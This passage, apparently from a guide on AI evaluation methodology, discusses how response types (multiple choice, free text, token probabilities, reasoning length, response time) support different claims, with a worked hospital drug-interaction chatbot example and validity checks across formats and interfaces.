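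Imitation of long solutions also does not fully explain the correlation with human times. Hu and Wang cite an experiment with models that learned to reason by copying the written reasoning of other models. Their average correlation with human times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they copied, which had learned through rewards for correct answers. Davidson's result suggests the same, because the hate speech decisions had no correct answers for a model to have learned.

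People and models tend to fail on the same problems. In Arthur's experiment, people got 82.5% right on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8% on those it failed, which is about the rate for guessing between two options. This strengthens the case that the same difficulty affects both people and models, but a problem may still be hard for each for different reasons.

### Why more tokens may not mean a better answer

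Longer reasoning can go with lower accuracy even when it helps, because a model may write more on harder questions. Suppose a model writes 200 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% right, but writes 2,000 on hard ones and gets 50% right. If the evaluator limits it to 200 tokens on the hard questions, its accuracy might fall to 30%. To find out whether longer reasoning helps, the evaluator has to vary its length on the same questions.

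Observational studies mostly find the pattern in this example. *How AI agents search* reports that programs that search for information usually took fewer steps when their final answer was correct, although the effects were small and did not appear in every system. These results don't show that shortening the reasoning would improve accuracy, because the questions that needed more steps were probably harder.

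Experiments that vary how much a model reasons give mixed results. Arthur found that a higher effort setting improved accuracy on the hardest third of the problems. In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), reasoning reduced some kinds of error in mechanical simulations by a factor of three to five, but some Qwen models did worse on part of the task with reasoning than without it. Reasoning sometimes increased running time more than tenfold.

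Some tokens seem to contribute almost nothing. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) made words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" less probable while a small DeepSeek model solved problems. The replies became about 1,000 tokens shorter, with little loss of accuracy. A token count that includes such words overstates the work the answer required.

Token counts are also hard to compare between models, because models differ in how much they write and in how they divide text into tokens. On Davidson's pairs of posts, o3 wrote 304 reasoning tokens on average and Qwen 3.5 9B wrote 2,101, but this doesn't mean that the task was seven times as hard for Qwen. It is safer to compare a model's count on one question with its counts on others.

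Reasoning length can show which answers need checking. On the 20% of pairs where a model reasoned the most, it agreed with the human participant 51% to 63% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 75% to 95% on the 20% where it reasoned the least. Davidson suggests sending decisions with unusually long reasoning to a human moderator.

A finer measure would reflect the work behind each token. A model passes every token through a stack of layers, and its prediction of the next token can change from layer to layer. Studies by Arthur and by Hu and Wang both point to a 2026 proposal by Chen and colleagues to measure effort inside the model, for instance by counting the tokens whose predictions are still changing in the deep layers. Neither study compared that count with human response times, and obtaining the count requires access to the model's internals, so the number of reasoning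 tokens remains the usual measure.

### Human time as a scale of difficulty

Human response times can also provide information about the questions. LSAC's *Test Process Data*, a research summary from the organisation that runs the American law school admission test, explains that the joint model can predict a question's difficulty from its time demand. In the Raven test that Guo and colleagues analysed, difficulty and time demand correlated at about 0.8.

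The time a task takes and its difficulty are different properties. Adding up 200 small numbers takes a long time, but most adults can do it. Naming the second most common gas in Mars's atmosphere takes a moment for people who know it, and an extra hour of thought won't help those who don't. Time is a better measure of difficulty for tasks that people solve in many steps than for tests of memory.

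Evaluators of AI systems use this scale to express ability in a unit that anyone can understand. They time skilled people on a range of tasks, let the model attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates its success to the human time $t$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a - b\log_2 t)}}$$

The time at which the curve passes 50% is the model's *time horizon*, which equals $2^{a/b}$. With $t$ in minutes and the invented values $a = 3$ and $b = 0.6$, the horizon is $2^5 = 32$ minutes. This model would succeed at 86% of tasks that take people four minutes and 23% of those that take about two hours.

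A model with a horizon of 32 minutes fails half of the tasks that take people about half an hour, so users can't rely on it for such tasks. The horizon doesn't measure the model's running time, which may be only seconds. If the evaluator requires 80% success instead of 50%, the same model's horizon drops to about six minutes.

The model's horizon also depends on whose time the evaluator records. An expert may need ten minutes for a repair that takes a newcomer two hours. If the evaluator leaves out people who gave up, the hardest tasks will seem shorter than they are. The horizon may also be quite different for programming tasks than for legal work.

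The same method can show how much a model depends on its written reasoning. The evaluator runs the tasks once with reasoning and once without, and compares the two horizons. If the model above could handle only one-minute tasks when it had to answer at once, the written steps would account for the difference between one minute and 32 minutes. This comparison requires short answers, because a model can solve part of the problem while writing a long one.

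Vankov and colleagues' experiment is a simple version of this comparison, without the time scale. GPT-OSS-120B did about as well on five of the six tasks without written reasoning, so the number of tokens it normally wrote on those tasks could not have measured the work it needed to reach the answer. The token count may be better evidence on problems that a model can't solve at once. Comparing the model's results with and without reasoning would test this.

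## Choosing, checking and reporting the response type

It is safer to choose the response type based on the claim that the score has to support. Evaluators often instead record whatever response earlier benchmarks recorded and decide afterwards what the score means.

### From the claim to the response

The choice takes five steps:

1. Write down the claim, with the conditions under which it should hold and the decision that depends on it.
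2. Name the behaviour that would show the claim to be true.
3. Record the response closest to that behaviour.
4. List what else could produce the same response.
5. Add a second type of response that would come out differently if one of those other explanations were right.

Suppose a school wants to claim that its 300 pupils can name the main gas in Mars's atmosphere. A short written answer is the closest response to that behaviour, because pupils have to name the gas without help. If the school can only afford machine marking, it has to use a multiple-choice question with four gases, and some pupils may pick the right one by guessing or by ruling out the others. The school therefore also asks 40 randomly chosen pupils to write their answer before they see the options.

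If 80% of all pupils pick B and 75% of the sample of 40 write "carbon dioxide" or "CO2", the multiple-choice answers are a fair substitute for written ones. If only 40% of the sample can write it, the multiple-choice results overstate how many pupils can name the gas. Blind guessing alone would not explain that gap, because if the other 60% guessed among the four options, only 55% of pupils would pick B (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25). Collecting written answers adds little work because only a sample of pupils has to give them.

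The purpose of an evaluation affects how much a flawed response type matters. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (Burden, Tešić and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 125 papers, distinguishes evaluators who compare systems from those who want assurance about one system. If a grader wrongly rejects one in ten correct answers from every model, the ranking of the models stays the same, but a model that is wrong 5% of the time appears to be wrong 14.5% of the time. That could mislead anyone deciding whether the model is safe to use.

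| Response | Claim it can support | Main rival explanation | Cost | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen option | Can tell the right answer from these wrong ones | Guessing, or clues in the options | Cheap to mark, but good distractors take work | People and all models |
| Short free answer | Can produce the answer unprompted | A grader that misses valid wordings or accepts vague ones | Moderate, mostly for clear questions and a checked grader | People and all models |
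| Long-form text | Can select, connect and explain facts | Length, fluency or the grader's taste | High, since experts must mark it or check a model that does | People and all models |
| Token probabilities | Prefers one wording to another in this prompt | How common or how long each wording is | Very low | Mostly downloadable models |
| Repeated replies | Gives this answer in a certain share of attempts | Test settings that differ from those in real use | One model run per reply | All models (people remember earlier attempts) |
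| Response time | A person had time to read and consider the question | Distraction, haste or reading speed | Almost nothing in a computer-based test | People |
| Number of reasoning tokens | Some questions take a model more work than others | A habit of writing at length | Almost nothing beyond the run itself | Models that reveal the count |

### Why right and wrong answers are not equal evidence

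Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a class knows the main gas on Mars. Pupils who know it pick B from a list 98% of the time but write it correctly only 80% of the time, because some misread the question or run out of time. Pupils who don't know it pick B 25% of the time and write the right gas 2% of the time. Because the class is evenly split, Bayes' rule takes a simple form:

$$P(\text{knows} \mid \text{result}) = \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{knows})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{knows}) + P(\text{result} \mid \text{does not know})}$$

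| Result | Chance that the pupil knows the gas |
|---|---|
| Right written answer | 0.80/(0.80 + 0.02) = 98% |
| Right choice | 0.98/(0.98 + 0.25) = 80% |
| Wrong written answer | 0.20/(0.20 + 0.98) = 17% |
| Wrong choice | 0.02/(0.02 + 0.75) = 3% |

Writing a correct answer is more demanding than selecting one, so a correct written answer is stronger evidence of knowledge, and a wrong selection is stronger evidence of ignorance. To show that a capability is present, an evaluator should therefore use a demanding response type, such as free text. To show that it is absent, they should use an undemanding one, such as multiple choice.

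The 98% holds only if there are no shortcuts. If a poster in the exam room names the gas and half the pupils who don't know it copy the answer, the figure falls to 62% (0.80/1.30).

Developmental psychologists face the same problem in interpreting failure. Infants of six to nine months cannot yet talk, but they look towards an object when someone names it, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, apply the psychologists' term *task demands* to language models, meaning challenges unrelated to the capability that the evaluator wants to measure. Putting the sums in an arithmetic test into a story adds a task demand, whereas using larger numbers makes the arithmetic itself more difficult.

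Hu and Frank tested whether task demands lower the performance of weak models more than that of strong ones. They used 13 downloadable base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. First, they compared having the models write an answer with having them choose among listed options, using token probabilities to determine the choice. The models had to continue patterns of digits and solve trick questions. In one trick question, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, the chair costs $10 more than the coat, and the model has to give the price of the coat. The correct answer is $1.50, but $3 comes to mind first. Like Hu and Levy, they also compared the probabilities the models assigned to words and sentences with the models' answers to questions about them.

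For tasks with right and wrong answers, the researchers measured the gap between the two methods in log odds:

$$\text{gap} = \ln\frac{p_{\text{low}}}{1-p_{\text{low}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{high}}}{1-p_{\text{high}}}$$

where $p_{\text{low}}$ is the accuracy with the less demanding method and $p_{\text{high}}$ the accuracy with the more demanding one. If a small model gets 60% right with options and 20% in writing, its gap is 1.8. A large model with 90% and 80% has a gap of 0.8.

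The gap shrank as models grew on digit patterns, word prediction and grammar, but not in every model family. On the trick questions, the trend was not statistically significant. The researchers also tested OLMo 7B on digit patterns and word prediction at ten points in its training. The less demanding methods revealed its abilities earlier.

Guessing among the listed options may account for part of the result on digit patterns. It can't explain the result on grammar, where both methods involve two alternatives, or on word prediction, which involves no choice. Listing options doesn't always make a task easier. Hu and Frank mention a study in which models did better when they wrote answers than when they chose among options that included deliberately difficult distractors.

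These were base models from 2024 or earlier, so the experiment doesn't show how large such gaps are in current chatbots. It does show that any comparison between unequal test-takers can exaggerate the difference in their knowledge, because the weaker one may lose marks for trouble with the format as well as for what it doesn't know.

Comparisons between people and models carry the same risk. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks when a difference in behaviour reflects a deep difference in capacity and when it is only superficial. Identical instructions can place different demands on people and models. A base model may fail to follow an answer format that any schoolchild knows, and a person, unlike a model, may be tired by question 200. An evaluator should try the least demanding response that models can give before concluding that they lack an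 ability people have. If models seem to outperform people, the evaluator should make sure that the people had practice, enough time and a reason to try before drawing that conclusion.

Sometimes, though, the ability to produce a certain type of response is part of what the evaluation is meant to measure. A hospital has no use for a chatbot that has the facts but can't explain them to a patient, even if its token probabilities favor the correct answers.

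### A worked design: drug interactions

In this invented example, a hospital is considering a chatbot to answer patients' questions about drug interactions, in which one medicine changes the effect of another. The hospital's claim is: "When patients ask in their own words whether they can take two medicines together, this chatbot identifies any important interaction and tells them what to do."

The evaluation tests a chatbot's replies to patients, so the main response is long-form text, collected from the product that patients will use. Pharmacists mark each reply on four points: whether it is right about the medicines interacting, names any risk, gives the right next step and avoids inventing other dangers. Half of the questions are about medicines that are safe together, because otherwise a chatbot that warned against every combination could get full marks.

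A failed reply could come from missing knowledge or poor communication. To tell these apart, the hospital collects two more responses about the same medicines, each in a fresh conversation. One is a short answer to a question such as "What is the main risk, if any, of taking warfarin with ibuprofen?", where the reference answer is bleeding. The other is a choice among four possible risks. The hospital doesn't need token probabilities, because its claim is about what patients will read. It records the waiting time only to check that patients won't give up before the reply arrives.

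The pilot uses 60 questions. The chatbot chooses the right option on 56 and gives the right short answer on 52, but only 42 of its long replies pass on all four points. Of the 18 failures, 11 identify the interaction but give no clear next step, 4 are refusals, and 3 are wrong about the interaction. The chatbot gave the right short answer in 12 of these 18 cases, so missing knowledge is not the main problem, and changing its instructions is more likely to help than giving it a larger database of medicines. Two pharmacists mark every pilot reply independently and rewrite any marking point they often disagree on.

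Questions written by hospital staff still don't capture how patients interact with a model. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, some with help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found, according to Nature Asia (2026), that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information and that the models sometimes gave misleading information. They concluded that existing benchmarks and simulated conversations fail to predict such problems.

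In the hospital's last stage, volunteers should therefore receive a list of medicines and type their own questions. If a volunteer forgets to mention warfarin, a good chatbot asks what else they take, and neither of the shorter formats can test whether it does. If 300 independent conversations contain no dangerous advice, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%.

### Checking whether scores follow the capability or the format

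The hospital also needs to know whether its three response types measure the same thing. Campbell and Fiske (1959) devised a check for this in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They described every test as a "trait-method unit" because its scores depend on both the trait and the method used to measure it. Separating the two influences requires at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

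The hospital chooses a second capability, recognising symptoms that need urgent care. It tests 40 models on both capabilities in all three formats, because one chatbot can't produce a correlation. Pharmacists can't read that many long replies, so a language model marks them. The table shows invented correlations between the models' scores.

| | Interactions, choice | Interactions, short | Interactions, long | Urgency, choice | Urgency, short |
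|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions, short | 0.65 | | | | |
| Interactions, long | 0.35 | 0.40 | | | |
| Urgency, choice | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.30 | | |
| Urgency, short | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.60 | |
| Urgency, long | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

Campbell and Fiske set four conditions. Scores for the same capability in different formats should correlate clearly above zero. They should correlate more strongly than scores that share neither capability nor format, and ideally more strongly than scores for different capabilities in the same format. The pattern of correlations among capabilities should also be the same regardless of format, though this is informative only with three or more capabilities.

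The multiple-choice and short-answer scores pass because they correlate more strongly for the same capability (0.65 for interactions and 0.60 for urgency) than scores for different capabilities do, whether in the same format (0.50 and 0.45) or in different formats (0.35). The long replies fail. Their scores for the two capabilities correlate at 0.85 with each other, but only at 0.30 to 0.40 with the other measures of the same capability, which is hardly more than with the multiple-choice and short-answer scores for the other capability (0.30 to 0.35). The marks for long replies evidently depend mostly on something that the two tests share, such as a style that the grading model favours.

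Random error in the scores can also lower a correlation. If $r$ is the observed correlation and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two scores, the estimate without such error is

$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_1\,\rho_2}}$$

If the short answers have a reliability of 0.80 and the long replies 0.90, correcting for measurement error raises the 0.40 for interactions only to 0.47. Marsh and colleagues extended Campbell and Fiske's framework to use latent correlations, which allow for this error. The correlations also vary by chance with the sample of models. With 40 models, the 95% interval around 0.40 runs from 0.10 to 0.63, and it should be wider if many of the models come from the same family. The interval around 0.85 starts at 0.73, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the failure.

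When two measures of a trait disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering three explanations: neither method measures the trait, only one does, or the trait is not a single thing. The hospital's multiple-choice and short-answer results agree, which counts against the first explanation. To decide between the other two, pharmacists mark 100 of the long replies for accuracy alone, without seeing the grading model's marks. If their marks agree with the short-answer results, the grading model is at fault. If they find that models with good short answers do give patients bad advice, advising patients is partly a separate ability. The hospital should then rely on the pharmacists' marks for long replies, because its claim is about advice to patients.

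One of Campbell and Fiske's examples suggests a possible fault in the grading. Observers watched a group and rated each member's popularity and expansiveness, or liking for other people. The two ratings correlated at 0.84, but the popularity ratings correlated at only 0.25 with popularity measured by the members' own choice of friends. The observers rated both traits in the same task, so a single impression could affect both ratings. The hospital can reduce this risk by using different graders for interactions and urgency, and by giving each grader one narrow marking point at a time. It should then repeat the check on new replies. It should not average the three formats into one score until the long replies pass.

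Real benchmarks, too, can rank models similarly more because they share a format than because they test the same concept. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. For tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they used a regression to estimate how much a shared concept and a shared format each contributed to the agreement between two benchmarks. Format had a weight of 0.275 and concept 0.138. When they classified format only by whether a language model marked the test, its weight was 0.526, and sharing a concept no longer predicted agreement.

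This is weaker evidence about format than the hospital's design would provide, because the benchmarks contained different questions and their developers often defined concepts loosely. But the comparison can reveal problems in individual benchmarks. Ranking models by their accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, gave an order closer to those from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. One BBQ question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, and a model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

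Passing the check doesn't prove validity. *EviDial* (2026), a study of automated depression assessment, used nine symptoms as the traits and five protocols as the methods. Results for the same symptom correlated at 0.738 across protocols, while those for different symptoms within one protocol correlated at 0.309. *EviDial* still warns that these correlations do not independently confirm construct validity. All the methods might share a fault. For example, if the hospital took all its questions from one outdated list of interactions, its three formats could produce the same wrong results.

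### How published benchmarks justify their responses

Liu and colleagues applied their evidence-centered framework to the papers that introduced three benchmarks. BoolQ consists of real yes-or-no questions, SuperGLUE combines eight language tasks, and HELM covered 15 data sets when it first appeared. When the developers justified their metrics at all, they usually called them "standard" or said they were following earlier work. They rarely explained how a metric captured the capability it was meant to measure.

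Sometimes the response had no clear connection to the claim. HELM reused BoolQ's questions to measure social bias, among other things, although the questions were not written for that purpose. One of its metrics counts words associated with demographic groups, such as surnames, in a model's output and compares the counts with an equal share for each group. HELM described the word lists but gave little reason for choosing those groups or for treating equal shares as the standard. SuperGLUE did not explain how tasks such as causal reasoning together measure general language understanding.

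HELM gives every model the same five worked examples for a data set, but BoolQ and SuperGLUE let users decide how to prepare a model, so two published scores may not be comparable.

Liu and colleagues read only the papers, not the benchmarks' websites or code, and three benchmarks from 2019 to 2022 are a small sample. The larger review by Bean and colleagues suggests that convention still has a strong influence. Of the benchmarks they examined, 81.3% used exact matching, and 40.7% used it alone. Only 31.2% of the articles compared their results with a more realistic setting.

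### The same model through a different interface

Developers normally test models through a programming interface, or API, which lets a script send requests, but most people use a chatbot on a website or in an app. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared these two routes for seven systems from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families. They put the questions from nine benchmarks to each system five times by both routes, always in a new conversation with memory turned off. They submitted matching requests within seconds of each other and graded all replies the same way.

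Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API than through the chatbot. The API was also more consistent, with two attempts at the same question both right or both wrong in 96.9% of cases, compared with 94.8% for the chatbot. Some accuracy differences were much larger, such as on WinoGrande, a test of commonsense reasoning, where GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower as a chatbot.

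The rankings of the seven systems by the two routes had an average correlation of only 0.52. The correlation was 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but 0.11 on MMLU, where all seven scored between about 92% and 96%. A lead of a point or two on an API leaderboard is therefore weak evidence about which chatbot is better.

Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. Adding approximate copies of the companies' hidden instructions brought consistency down to about the chatbots' level but barely changed the average gap in accuracy. Changing the temperature or top-p had no significant effect on accuracy, and changing the amount of reasoning mattered in only one test. They could not verify that the chatbot and the API used the same version of a model, so different versions may explain part of the gap. Whatever the cause, the hospital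 has to test the product that its patients will use.

### What a report must state

A single total score can hide how models differ by response type. Li and colleagues tested models on 10,012 questions from teachers' examinations, about 11% of which required written answers. When every question counted equally, Gemma 4 26B beat Gemma 4 12B by 78.8% to 75.7%. When written answers counted for a third of the score, the smaller model led by 79.0% to 77.5%. The second calculation also weighted three countries equally, but that change alone would have left the larger model ahead. Readers can choose their own weights only if they have a separate score for each response type.

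A report should state:

- the claim, the decision that depends on it, and the people or models it covers;
- the model version, the product or API, the settings and the dates of the test;
- exactly what the test-taker saw, including the instructions, any options and their order;
- the response recorded and the evidence rule, including the treatment of refusals, unreadable replies and rapid guesses;
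- who or what graded the responses, and how well the grades agreed with those of human experts on a sample;
- a separate score for each response type, with its margin of error and the number of attempts per question;
- the rival explanations considered, and the result of the second response type that tested them;
- where readers can find the individual responses, or the reason for withholding them.
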